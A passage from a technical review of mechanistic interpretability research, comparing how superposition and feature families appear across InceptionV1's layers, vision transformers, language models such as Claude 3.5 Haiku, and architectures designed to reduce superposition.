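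A second set of tests used linear regression to predict each neuron of one network from a combination of another network's features. This requires separating only the features used as predictors. Autoencoder features generally gave better predictions than neurons did. But when the researchers used autoencoder features as both predictors and targets, the scores were lower than those for neurons in every case except the largest toy network. They attribute this partly to the combined errors of two autoencoders, which shows that these errors are large enough to affect the soft matching results too.

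They also used the networks' deepest layers to predict activity in the human visual cortex, recorded while people looked at photographs. For the person whose results appear in the main text, switching to autoencoder features improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer. The autoencoder never trained on brain data, which suggests that its features are not merely artefacts of the method. However, they did not test a shallower layer, so the results cannot show whether the benefit grows with depth.

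### Scores for individual neurons

In the largest layer-by-layer survey, by contrast, deeper layers tended to score higher for interpretability. Zimmermann and colleagues applied their automated interpretability score to units at every depth of 835 vision models, excluding the first and last layers. For most types of layer, the average score started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily, and fell again in the last tenth. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between depth and score was 0.85 after the researchers averaged the layers into 30 groups.

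The high start and early fall are consistent with the first layers having unusually little superposition. But if superposition kept growing and made neurons harder to understand, we would not expect the long rise afterwards.

The score and superposition can rise together, because a neuron with several recognisable meanings can still score well. Whole objects are also easier to compare than subtle textures, so scores could rise with depth even if each neuron had more meanings.

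The same study found no systematic difference in score between a network's original units and the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder. If superposition strongly affected the score, separating the features should have raised it. Either the autoencoders failed to separate them or, more likely, mixing features has little effect on the score. The depth curve is also an average across many designs, and InceptionV1's own curve might look different, since it had the highest average score of all 835 models.

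Measures designed to detect separate meanings in a neuron fit the superposition account better. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) compared layer3 and layer4, the last two stages of a residual network. The median neuron in layer4 had a higher polysemanticity score than three-quarters of the neurons in layer3. The highest-scoring neurons in layer3 tended to respond to textures and simple patterns such as fur, stripes and arches, while those in layer4 responded to more complex features, including parts of objects.

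This is the most direct evidence of an increase with depth, but it comes from comparing two late stages. Polysemanticity may also be easier to detect in late layers. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) examined only ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, partly because the researchers suspected that its more meaningful concepts would be easier to separate. A person or program can easily tell dogs from cars but might mistake two kinds of fine texture for one. Some of the measured increase could therefore be due to mixtures being easier to notice in later layers.

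Evidence from an early layer is harder to interpret. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for directions that were easier to understand than single neurons. They grouped similar activation vectors and used the centre of each group as a direction. They then scored each direction by the similarity of the five images that activated it most. Their measure of image similarity had predicted human choices best in early layers, so they ran the main analysis only on the first of four stages of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

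The directions scored higher than the stage's 256 neurons, even when compared with only the half that were easiest to interpret. This does not necessarily mean that early layers have substantial superposition. The improvement did not depend on finding more features than neurons, since 128 directions did about as well as 512, and better axes for the same space could produce it. Grouping images by their activations also favours directions whose top images look alike.

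Klindt and colleagues found that directions were more interpretable than individual neurons in untrained networks as well as trained ones. An untrained network has learned no features to pack together, so finding directions that are more interpretable than neurons is not enough to show that training created superposition. The study has no comparable result for deeper layers, so it cannot show whether early layers have less superposition than late ones.

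The automated measures also give conflicting results for whole networks. Zimmermann and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to have less interpretable units, whereas *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* reports that smaller, less accurate convolutional models usually scored lower. Until such measures agree on which of two networks is easier to understand, a modest difference between two layers of one network is weak evidence. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) asked participants to predict where in a new image a feature would fire and to describe what it represented. These tasks would be harder to pass if the feature had a mixture of meanings. The study compared six vision transformers, but the same tasks could compare the layers of InceptionV1.

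### Autoencoders on InceptionV1's late layers

In 2024 Gorton extended the work on early vision to mixed5b, the last block before InceptionV1's classifier. According to Bozoukov, Gorton used an autoencoder to find interpretable features in the layer's polysemantic neurons and traced a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b. This shows that at least some of the meaning in late neurons can be recovered.

Bozoukov's own autoencoders cover the five layers between early vision and mixed5a. To connect features across these layers, he removed the activation vector most closely related to a feature, looked for the vector in the next layer that changed most, and found the feature there that pointed in the most similar direction. The Circuits researchers had instead read curve circuits directly from the weights between neurons. Bozoukov's method identifies features that affect one another, but it does not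 reveal an algorithm the way the curve detector's arc of positive weights does.

Neither project measured how much superposition the layers contain. The size of an autoencoder's dictionary is not a reliable measure of it, and many of the dictionary's directions may be inactive. Bozoukov cites an autoencoder with 34 million directions, of which only 12 million were active, and he used a different type of autoencoder partly to avoid inactive directions.

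One way to get a more meaningful count is to consider how evenly a layer uses its features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) does this with entropy, after extracting features with a sparse autoencoder. If feature i accounts for a share pᵢ of the layer's activity, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and e raised to the power H gives an effective number of features. Four features with equal shares count as 4. If one has a share of 97% and the others have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing the effective number by the number of neurons would allow a fair comparison between mixed3b, with 480 neurons, and mixed5b, with 1,024.

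Features that never fire would not affect this count, but dividing a manifold into several features would inflate it. If an autoencoder divides a circle into 24 equally active directions, they count as 24 features even though they lie in a plane. Early layers have many features for edges and curves at different angles, so the measure could exaggerate superposition in those layers and make the increase with depth look smaller than it is. Grouping the directions from each manifold before calculating the entropy would reduce this problem.

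### Depth, width or rarity

Depth affects superposition only indirectly, by influencing what a layer represents, how many neurons it has and what the next layer uses from it.

Narrow layers do not explain the trend. InceptionV1 has 480 neurons in mixed3b, 832 in mixed4e and 1,024 in mixed5b, so superposition can increase only if the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons. The deep ResNet50 layer that Longon and colleagues tested was four times as wide as the intermediate one, yet autoencoders improved the match only in the deep layer. In their vision transformer, the two layers were equally wide, and the deeper one still showed the larger gain.

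Width may still matter among layers that do similar work. Zimmermann and colleagues found that wider convolutional and linear layers had more interpretable units, as one would expect if extra neurons reduced sharing. The correlation was 0.94, but it came from only five groups of layers, and for batch normalisation layers it was 0.41. The researchers warn that depth could confound the result, since wider layers are often deeper.

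*PURE* (2024) suggests the opposite. It split the images that most activated each neuron into two groups and measured how much more similar the images were within each group than before the split. In a penultimate layer with 2,048 neurons, similarity rose much more for a few hundred neurons than for the rest, which suggests that those neurons had at least two meanings. The increases seemed smaller in ResNet-34, whose penultimate layer has only 512 neurons. A narrower layer might thus be less polysemantic, perhaps because a smaller network learns fewer features. Polysemanticity should depend on the number of useful features per neuron, which none of these comparisons measured.

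Superposition might stop growing, or even decrease, in the last block of InceptionV1. After mixed5b, the network only has to distinguish about 1,000 categories, and 1,024 dimensions could in principle give each category its own direction. Polysemantic neurons there would not rule this out, since they can also arise without superposition, from rotated axes or because the classification loss favors mixed neurons.

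Rarity is the explanation with the most theoretical support, but there is little direct evidence for it in trained vision models. Zimmermann and colleagues found that sparsely firing units were no easier for people to interpret, but this is weak evidence against the theory, which is about how rare each feature is rather than how rarely a neuron fires. A neuron that combines ten features, each active at 0.1% of positions, can fire as often as a neuron with a single feature active at 1%.

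Tracking one network through training comes closer to a controlled comparison, because each layer's depth and width stay fixed. The automated score for a ResNet-50 rose to about 0.93 during the first of 100 passes through ImageNet, then declined for the rest of training. The later layers contributed most of the initial rise. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple colour and shape detectors, which are easy to understand, and later replaces them with more complex features. If they are right, what a layer represents affects its interpretability even when its depth and width don't change. But the new features could be harder to understand because they are complex, because they are rare or because they share neurons, and the score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

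A more decisive experiment would change only how common a feature is. One could train copies of InceptionV1 on the same categories but with different proportions of car photographs, and check whether mixed4d keeps a dedicated car neuron when cars are common. Each proportion would need several training runs from different random starting points, because a single network might develop such a neuron by chance. If rarity drives the mixing, the car signal should become concentrated in fewer neurons as cars become more common, even though the layer's depth and width stay the same.

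## What carries over to other vision networks and to language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from a single training run of InceptionV1. Early vision is useful as a proxy only if other networks share its structure. Other convolutional networks have a lot in common with InceptionV1, vision transformers process the same kinds of images differently, and language models don't take images as input.

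### Other convolutional networks

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 as well as in InceptionV1. They also saw a couple of low-level features recur in InceptionV3, in models trained on photographs of places, and in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch. VGG19 lacks InceptionV1's branches, and ResNetV2-50 has shortcuts that skip layers, so the detectors don't depend on InceptionV1's particular design.

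To go beyond such anecdotes, researchers would first have to show that two networks contain the same feature, not just correlated ones. For example, a fur detector in one network and a dog-body detector in another will fire for many of the same photographs. Researchers would then have to show that similar weights connect the matching features across several layers.

Bruintjes and colleagues searched for rotated copies automatically, which is more systematic, but their search did not identify the patterns that the copied features detect. Nearly all of these networks were also trained on ImageNet, so their similarities may come as much from the photographs as from anything general about neural networks.

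### A possible counterpart in the mouse brain

Olah and colleagues suggested a more ambitious test of universality. They thought it would be very strong evidence if neuroscientists found a feature in a brain that they had first learned of from an artificial network. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, report cells that resemble them. The researchers showed mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs, recorded thousands of neurons in the first visual area of the cortex, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. They then used this model to generate 20 images for each neuron. The images had to differ from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response to each at 85% or more of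 the response to the neuron's best image. The Circuits researchers used a similar method to check whether a curve detector had a second meaning. When the mice saw the generated images, the neurons responded about 75% as strongly as they did to their best image.

Many of the neurons had a receptive field with two parts. One part had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a particular texture. In a random sample of neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part in 77% of cases, and the reverse was true in only 5%. Ding and colleagues note that this closely parallels high-low frequency detectors.

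To test whether such neurons detect boundaries, the researchers took outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with different stripes. They ran the test on their model of the neurons, not on the mice. In the model, 99% of the neurons preferred an image that contained a boundary, and 39% preferred one where the two sides differed only in how fine the stripes were. Most simulated cells of the classical kinds preferred uniform stripes. The model is a convolutional network fitted to responses to ImageNet photographs, so some of the modeled neurons' preferences could come from the network rather than from the real neurons.

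The match is also inexact. Replacing the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs reduced the mouse neurons' responses to 55%, so the coarse side of their receptive field has to contain something fairly specific, whereas the detectors in InceptionV1 respond to coarse texture mostly regardless of its orientation. The detectors also make up only 15 of the 256 neurons in their layer, while most of the sampled mouse neurons had the frequency bias.

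Ding and colleagues were not looking for high-low frequency detectors, so they are less likely to have seen a resemblance because they wanted one. However, this also means nobody had specified beforehand how close the match had to be. The result is encouraging for universality, but it falls short of the successful prediction that Olah and colleagues had in mind.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of an image with a vector, and every layer adds to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. The attention part of a layer lets each patch take in information from any other patch, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood.

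*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports the broadest study of features in these networks. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer of three models: a classifier (trained on labelled images), CLIP (trained to match images with captions) and DINOv2 (trained on images alone). They labelled about 6,600 features by hand. In the classifier, early features mostly detected simple properties such as colours and lines, and later features detected objects and their parts, much as in convolutional networks.

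The classifier also has curve detectors in its second layer. Each fires for drawn curves at a specific angle, and together they cover all angles. The researchers traced one feature, for the upper half of a curve, back through the network. Colour-contrast features feed line detectors, line detectors feed a simple curve detector, and both kinds of detector feed the final feature. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in a similar order.

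The evidence for this circuit is weaker than the evidence for InceptionV1's. The researchers estimated each connection by multiplying how far the earlier feature exceeded its usual value by how much a small change in it would affect the later feature. To keep the circuits small, they averaged each feature over all the patches, so the result indicates that lines contribute to the curve feature but not where those lines have to be. In InceptionV1, people could read the connection as an algorithm for detecting curves because the positive weights formed an arc.

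Some early features in the transformer also detect a shape only when it lines up with the grid of patches, a limitation that convolution avoids. For example, one first-layer feature detects L-shaped corners but does not fire when the corner falls across several patches. A transformer might therefore need several features to do the job of one convolutional neuron, which would increase the pressure to use superposition. The transformer also has early features for particular rows, columns and patches, whereas a convolutional network represents position through the layout of its activations.

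In a blind test, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the autoencoder features easier to interpret than raw neurons at every layer. Features in the early and late layers were generally clearer than those in the middle. The neurons were presumably coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so rotated axes could explain why they were harder to interpret, even if the first layers of a vision transformer contain little superposition.

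In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) showed CLIP 500 drawings of coloured shapes and found neurons that responded to several properties, including one that preferred both circles and squares. Rotated axes could again explain the mixing, because they examined the outputs of the network's MLP blocks, but they treat it as proof of superposition. CLIP also tended to confuse pairs of properties that shared neurons, though they describe the correlation as weak.

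Autoencoder features need their own controls. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares features from trained and random-weight autoencoders on four layers of CLIP. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had clearer meanings, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the difference from the random ones was not always sharp. The comparison covers only rarely active features, which the researchers judged by looking at photographs. The transformer's curve detectors are more convincing than most labelled features because they also passed a test with drawn curves.

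The best evidence that the features matter in CLIP and DINOv2 comes from removing everything else. The three-model study kept only the most important features for a given image and measured how much of the network's preference for the correct class remained. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the score was 94% for the classifier, 85% for DINOv2 and 82% for CLIP. Circuits of raw neurons scored 61%, 43% and 32%, respectively. The features are therefore much better units than the neurons, though this could again be because the neurons' axes are arbitrary.

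### Why language models are a harder case

Language models are also transformers, with tokens (words or fragments of words) in place of patches. They have the same kind of residual stream, so nobody can list their features by going through its coordinates one at a time. The hidden neurons in each MLP block, unlike the residual stream, have an activation function, but they affect neurons in other blocks only through the residual stream. Finding the weight between two neurons in different blocks therefore means multiplying the first neuron's output weights by the second's input weights across this shared space, much as with InceptionV1's bottlenecks.

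Attention makes the weights harder to interpret in another way. A convolutional weight connects positions the same distance and direction apart in every image. In a language model, the text determines which earlier tokens an attention head takes information from, so two features may be strongly connected in one sentence and unconnected in another.

Many of a language model's features must also be even rarer than the breed-specific features in InceptionV1's later layers. For example, a feature for a minor politician might be relevant at one token in a million. This rarity increases the pressure on features to share dimensions.

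Finally, the clearest families of features in early vision come from rotation, but no comparable operation applies to all text. If families form only where the input has an obvious symmetry, most of a language model's features might not belong to a family.

### A family that tracks line length

Besides the neurons for word fragments in particular languages, Olah thought it easy to imagine families of language-model features for famous people or emotions. These families are much looser than the curve family, because there is no gradual change from one famous person to another that would activate one feature after the next.

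Gurnee and colleagues found a family in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that does allow this kind of test. Some text, such as old email, has line breaks at a fixed width. To predict the next break, a model has to know how many characters are in the current line, although it receives only a list of tokens. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Rewrapping changes each word's position in its line without changing the words, so it serves the same purpose as rotating the photographs of curves.

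In the first layers, researchers found ten features that respond to different character counts. For example, one fires between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65. As the count rises, each feature fades as the next becomes active, and the ranges get wider. The researchers compare these features to curve detectors and to place cells, which are neurons in animals' brains that fire at particular locations.

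The ten features lie along a single curve. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each of the 150 counts and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages. The ten features alone could roughly reconstruct the curve, with slight kinks at the features. The curve family in InceptionV1 has similar proportions. It has ten plain curve neurons in mixed3b, and six dimensions capture 89% of the variance in the block's response. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since the two teams measured different things.

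When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions from the representation, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the representation of one count with that of another, this changed whether the model started a new line. Research on InceptionV1's curve manifold has not included an equivalent test, so the evidence from the language model is better in this respect.

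The model computes the count very differently from the way InceptionV1 detects curves. Several attention heads in the first layer each make a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the last line break, using an average length of about four characters per token and correcting for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output varies almost along a straight line, but the outputs add up to a curve, which heads in the next layer refine.

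Other heads compare the count with the width of the line. The model represents both quantities as curves, but in the residual stream even the best-matching points have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. One head rotates the curves so that each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. As a result, whatever the width, the head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

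Here, as in InceptionV1, a large table of connections reduces to a rule about differences. The strength of the match depends mainly on the difference between count and width, just as the weights between two families of curve detectors in InceptionV1 depend mainly on the angle between the detectors.

Still, this is a favourable case. Line length is a single number that researchers can control, and the paper describes the task as a kind of perception. The paper also says that it shows such structure exists but does not give a general method for finding it. The researchers first tried to study the mechanism without the autoencoder features and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities.

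For features without such tests, the quality of the autoencoder matters more. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also includes an experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, with the dictionary's directions frozen instead of trained. The best single feature then scored 0.67 at predicting labels, compared with 0.72 after full training. The gap was larger on a test of editing the model's behaviour, where the scores were 0.56 and 0.72. A feature that predicts a concept well is therefore only modest evidence that the autoencoder has found one of the model's own features.

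### Why the months form a circle

Several studies have found that language models arrange the months of the year in a circle, which resembles the circle of curve orientations in vision models. But a language model learns about the months from text, not from images in which the rotation is visible. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle of months to which words appear near each other.

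They measure the association between words i and j as

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words appear close together and Pᵢ is how common word i is. The association is positive when the words appear together more often than chance would predict. Simple word embedding models learn the strongest patterns in this matrix, its leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

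How strongly two months are associated depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January is related to February about as strongly as June is to July. The eigenvectors of a matrix with this property are always sines and cosines.

The four seasons make a smaller example. Suppose that each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.3 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. Leaving out a component that all four share, the embeddings are

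| Season | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.71 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.71 | −0.32 |
| Summer | −0.71 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.71 | −0.32 |

The first two coordinates place the seasons around a circle. The third goes up and down twice a year, which bends the circle into a saddle shape. Twelve months allow more of these faster waves, which make the circle ripple. These waves are the same kind of harmonic that appeared in InceptionV1's response to a rotating curve.

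Karkada and colleagues found that these predictions closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of a large language model. The months still formed a circle in word embeddings of moderate size after they removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. Many other words, such as those for weather and holidays, also vary with the time of year, and their statistics are enough to put the months in order.

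So text does have symmetries, but they are in its statistics and apply to particular groups of words. Moving every month forward by one would leave the associations among the months nearly unchanged, even though many sentences about Christmas would no longer make sense. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to a much wider range of symmetries and use it to explain, for example, why language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere.

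A network can also develop this kind of geometric structure when its inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the compass direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the network could not learn which cities tend to occur together, but it still learned a map. A linear readout fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that encoded the coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing those directions reduced it to 22%.

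The network's task required the coordinates. Claude's character counts are probably more like this map than like the months, because a token has only one position in its line, so two counts can never occur together. Curve orientation is probably similar, since a patch of an image rarely contains two plain curves at different angles. A circle of months and a circle of curves can therefore look alike but have different causes.

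### Whether related features end up together

Olah expected superposition to scatter related features, but work by Prieto and colleagues on correlated features shows it can also bring them together.

In the storage model, the interference on feature i is the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ over the other features j. If feature j usually appears with feature i, a positive overlap between their directions raises the reading when it should be high. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

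Suppose a network with no biases has one dimension for two features, each of which is either on or off and is present 10% of the time. If the features' directions are opposite, the readings are perfect when only one feature is present, but both are zero when the features occur together. If the features share the same direction, with weights of 0.71, the readings are perfect when both features are present, but each reading is ½ when only one feature is present.

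| How often the second feature accompanies the first | Average squared error, opposite directions | Average squared error, same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 40% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Sharing a direction becomes better for two features once each is present in more than a third of the cases where the other is. In one dimension, this merges them completely. With more dimensions, related features can overlap partially and remain distinguishable.

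Elhage and colleagues had seen correlated features take nearby directions in their toy models. Prieto and colleagues tested whether this also happens with the statistics of real text. They took the 10,000 most common words in a set of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the", and recorded which of them appeared in each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs, then trained autoencoders to compress these lists. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clear clusters, such as verbs, names and sports. With 800 dimensions, the clusters were weaker, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay.

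Weight decay favours clusters because they need smaller weights. Giving each of 10,000 words a direction of length 1 requires a total squared length of about 10,000, while projecting all the words onto 200 shared dimensions requires only 200. Language models probably have far more features than dimensions, and developers often train them with weight decay, so both conditions that favoured clusters should apply to them. Studies that used sparse autoencoders on language models have found related features close together.

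The same autoencoder can use both arrangements. In one with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most common words, while another 4,073 needed a ReLU to filter out interference. Prieto and colleagues don't have a full theory of when each mechanism dominates, so Olah's expectation may still be right for rare features that are largely unrelated.

If related features overlap, a researcher trying to recover a model's structure can find features related to a given one by looking for similar directions, without first undoing all of the superposition. But this overlap also makes some familiar methods less reliable.

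For example, the autoencoder could hardly detect the word "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but it did much better in real text, where words such as the band members' surnames helped. The other words improved the result in 81% of the test samples that contained "Beatles". The Circuits researchers had tested curve detectors with simple drawings that contained little except a curve. An equally isolated test of "Beatles" would suggest that the autoencoder had not stored the word.

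Constructive interference may also meet only one of the two definitions of an interference weight that Olah, Turner and Conerly proposed. A weight from "John Lennon" to "Beatles" could count as interference under the first, because a larger network would have room to represent the two separately and would not need the weight. It would not count under the second, because removing it would make the smaller network worse. Deleting everything in a model that looks like interference could therefore remove useful knowledge about which things go together.

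A cluster is also different from a feature family. In the autoencoders, "Christmas" lies near "December" because the two words appear together. The members of a family such as the curve detectors are alike because they do the same job for different values of a quantity like orientation, and they may never occur together. A researcher who looks for similar directions can therefore find a topic and still miss the more regular organisation that makes early vision easy to describe.

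### How much early vision guided these findings

Research on early vision has directly guided some later work on language models and vision transformers, both in what to look for and in how to check for it. Gurnee and colleagues credit Olah, a member of their team, with predicting that feature manifolds would have ripples. Gorton then observed the ripples in InceptionV1, before the team studied them in Claude. The research on vision transformers used the Circuits researchers' test with drawn curves to look for the same features and a similar circuit.

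But researchers also knew of much of this structure from other work. By 2013, they had noticed that the step from one word's embedding to a related word's was often the same for many pairs. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2019, a year before the first Circuits article, that a simple network trained on periodic data develops a circular representation. Researchers had also seen ripples in the way GPT-2 encodes a token's position. Gurnee and colleagues started from a map of the features involved in one line-break prediction, and recognised the family only after finding its members.

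Finding a rippled circle in both InceptionV1 and a language model is weak evidence that the two networks work alike, because the same mathematics can produce that shape regardless of how much superposition a network has. Sines and cosines appear whenever the similarity between two things depends only on the distance between them, and compressing such a pattern into a few dimensions produces ripples. This is true of months, character counts and curve angles.

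The more distinctive lesson of early vision is that people can read an algorithm from the weights between features. This lesson carries over only partly to the language model. The rule that compares character count with line width is as orderly as the curve circuit, but researchers needed a dictionary of 10 million features, specially prepared text and much trial and error to find it.

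## Other low-superposition systems compared with early vision

When researchers began studying early vision in 2020, they had few other networks with readable neurons. They have since built several kinds of network that should contain less superposition, and they can now use sparse autoencoders to describe networks that contain a lot of it. An ideal proxy would have known features, so that researchers could check their interpretations. It would also perform a natural task, become readable through ordinary training, and compute something complicated enough to be informative.

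### Toy models and digit classifiers

Researchers can be sure of the true features only in toy models. Elhage and colleagues also found that they could easily remove superposition from these models just by adding a penalty on the hidden activations, λ Σᵢ |hᵢ|, to the training loss. This raises reconstruction error, because the network drops features that aren't important enough to offset the penalty.

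But a toy model contains only the features its designers thought of. Nobody could have discovered high-low frequency detectors in one, and it would develop families of rotated features only if someone had put rotation into the data.

Classifying handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset is closer to a natural task. In the failed attempt that Anthropic reported in January 2024, researchers applied dictionary learning (the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders) to classifiers with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. The resulting features often looked interpretable. Many responded to one way of drawing a particular digit and raised the network's score for that digit. The researchers found no features for edges, lines or loops, which they would have expected in the early layers of a convolutional network.

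These templates might be what the classifiers really represent. An image contains only one digit, so two templates never occur together and can share neurons with little interference. But the method might instead have just grouped similar images. If a network had a definite number of features, the reconstruction error would ideally fall steeply until the dictionary reached that number and then level off. The researchers looked for this bend but did not find it. Accurate reconstruction required either about as many features as there were images in the dataset or many active features per image.

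Convolution may give early vision an advantage over these classifiers, because a filter that covers a few pixels cannot store a template of a whole object.

### Limiting how many neurons fire

Bricken and colleagues first tried to train language models without superposition, and went as far as letting only one neuron fire at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things, because cross-entropy loss can favour polysemantic neurons.

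Less extreme limits caused other problems. In a one-layer model that Anthropic trained to have sparse activations, one neuron responded to three unrelated kinds of text, including "'s" after "it" and "of" after "many". No other neuron fired to distinguish them, but the model could still tell them apart by combining the neuron's activation with information in the residual stream, which bypasses the neurons.

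When the researchers removed this bypass, the model used the strength of a neuron's activation instead. One neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" of "diplomacy", and the model predicted a suitable continuation for each. This could work if, for example, a neuron's activation x is 1 for feature A, 2 for B and 3 for C, and the model scores the three matching predictions as x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8. The scores are then 1, 0 and −3 for A, 2, 3 and 2 for B, and 3, 6 and 7 for C, so the correct prediction always scores highest. A single direction carries all three features, which is harder to untangle than ordinary superposition.

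**Softmax linear units.** Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function to

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax gives each neuron a positive weight that is larger for stronger activations, and the weights sum to 1. Strong neurons therefore suppress weak ones. If one neuron out of four carries a feature, the activations (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the same feature is spread evenly over all four, (2, 2, 2, 2) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the vector's length falls from 4 to 1. This encourages features to line up with neurons.

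On its own, the change made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step, which rescales the activations, recovered almost all of the lost performance. But it probably also allowed some superposition to return, because rescaling can restore a spread-out feature that the softmax had shrunk.

In a blind test, evaluators spent a minute or two looking at the text that most strongly activated each neuron. They found a plausible meaning for about 60% of neurons in the modified models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones. For the largest models, with 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%. The researchers later became more pessimistic about the test because it leaves out weak activations, which the studies of curve detectors included.

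**Wider layers.** Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, had more success by giving the model many more neurons. Their five-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP block and keeps at most the eight most active for each token. They tested 100 random neurons by having a language model describe each one from the text that activated it most, then use the description to predict whether new examples would activate it. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

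The readable model was eight times as wide as the ordinary model, which needed only 1,024 neurons per block. With so many neurons, fewer features have to share one, which may be why the readable model largely avoided the problem Bricken and colleagues encountered.

The neurons are still connected less directly than those of early vision. Each one writes its output to a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so the outputs of thousands of neurons must overlap there. The weights between blocks can therefore contain interference even if every neuron responds to only one feature. Early vision has this problem only at its bottlenecks.

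### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides a layer's neurons into groups called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token. Developers use this design to save computation, but Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that it should also reduce superposition. An ordinary layer computes every neuron for every input, so the computation for a neuron reserved for a rare feature is usually wasted. If the model can skip that neuron's expert when it isn't needed, a dedicated neuron requires much less computation.

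Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, measured superposition in toy models that stored 100 features. They compared an ordinary model with 20 dimensions to models that divided 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. As the number of experts rose, the number of features per dimension fell towards one. The ordinary model had a lower reconstruction error, though the gap became small with many experts. Chaudhari and colleagues didn't measure whether features lined up with neurons, so their result doesn't by itself imply that the neurons are readable.

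In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared neurons in 12 full-size language models, some mixture-of-experts and some ordinary. They trained simple classifiers to recognise 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of code, from the activations of only a few neurons. In the mixture-of-experts models, classifiers using a single neuron often did nearly as well as those using many, whereas in the ordinary models they usually needed several. The advantage was larger in models that used a smaller fraction of their experts for each token.

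Part of this advantage may come from the method. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best result from any layer and, in models with experts, from any expert. Models that use a small fraction of their experts tend to have many of them, which gives them more chances to contain a neuron that scores well. The test also doesn't measure whether a neuron that detects a given concept responds to anything else. A neuron that detects both LaTeX brackets and Korean text could pass a test for brackets if the comparison examples contained no Korean.

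### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited connections more severely than activations. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number kept until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many channels of the residual stream.

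The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of a model that could perform the task when everything else was fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. An early neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or individual channels) and nine connections. Its main components have only 41 connections in total, including those nine. By comparison, a curve detector in mixed3b has 6,400 expanded weights, and researchers have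 not explained most of them.

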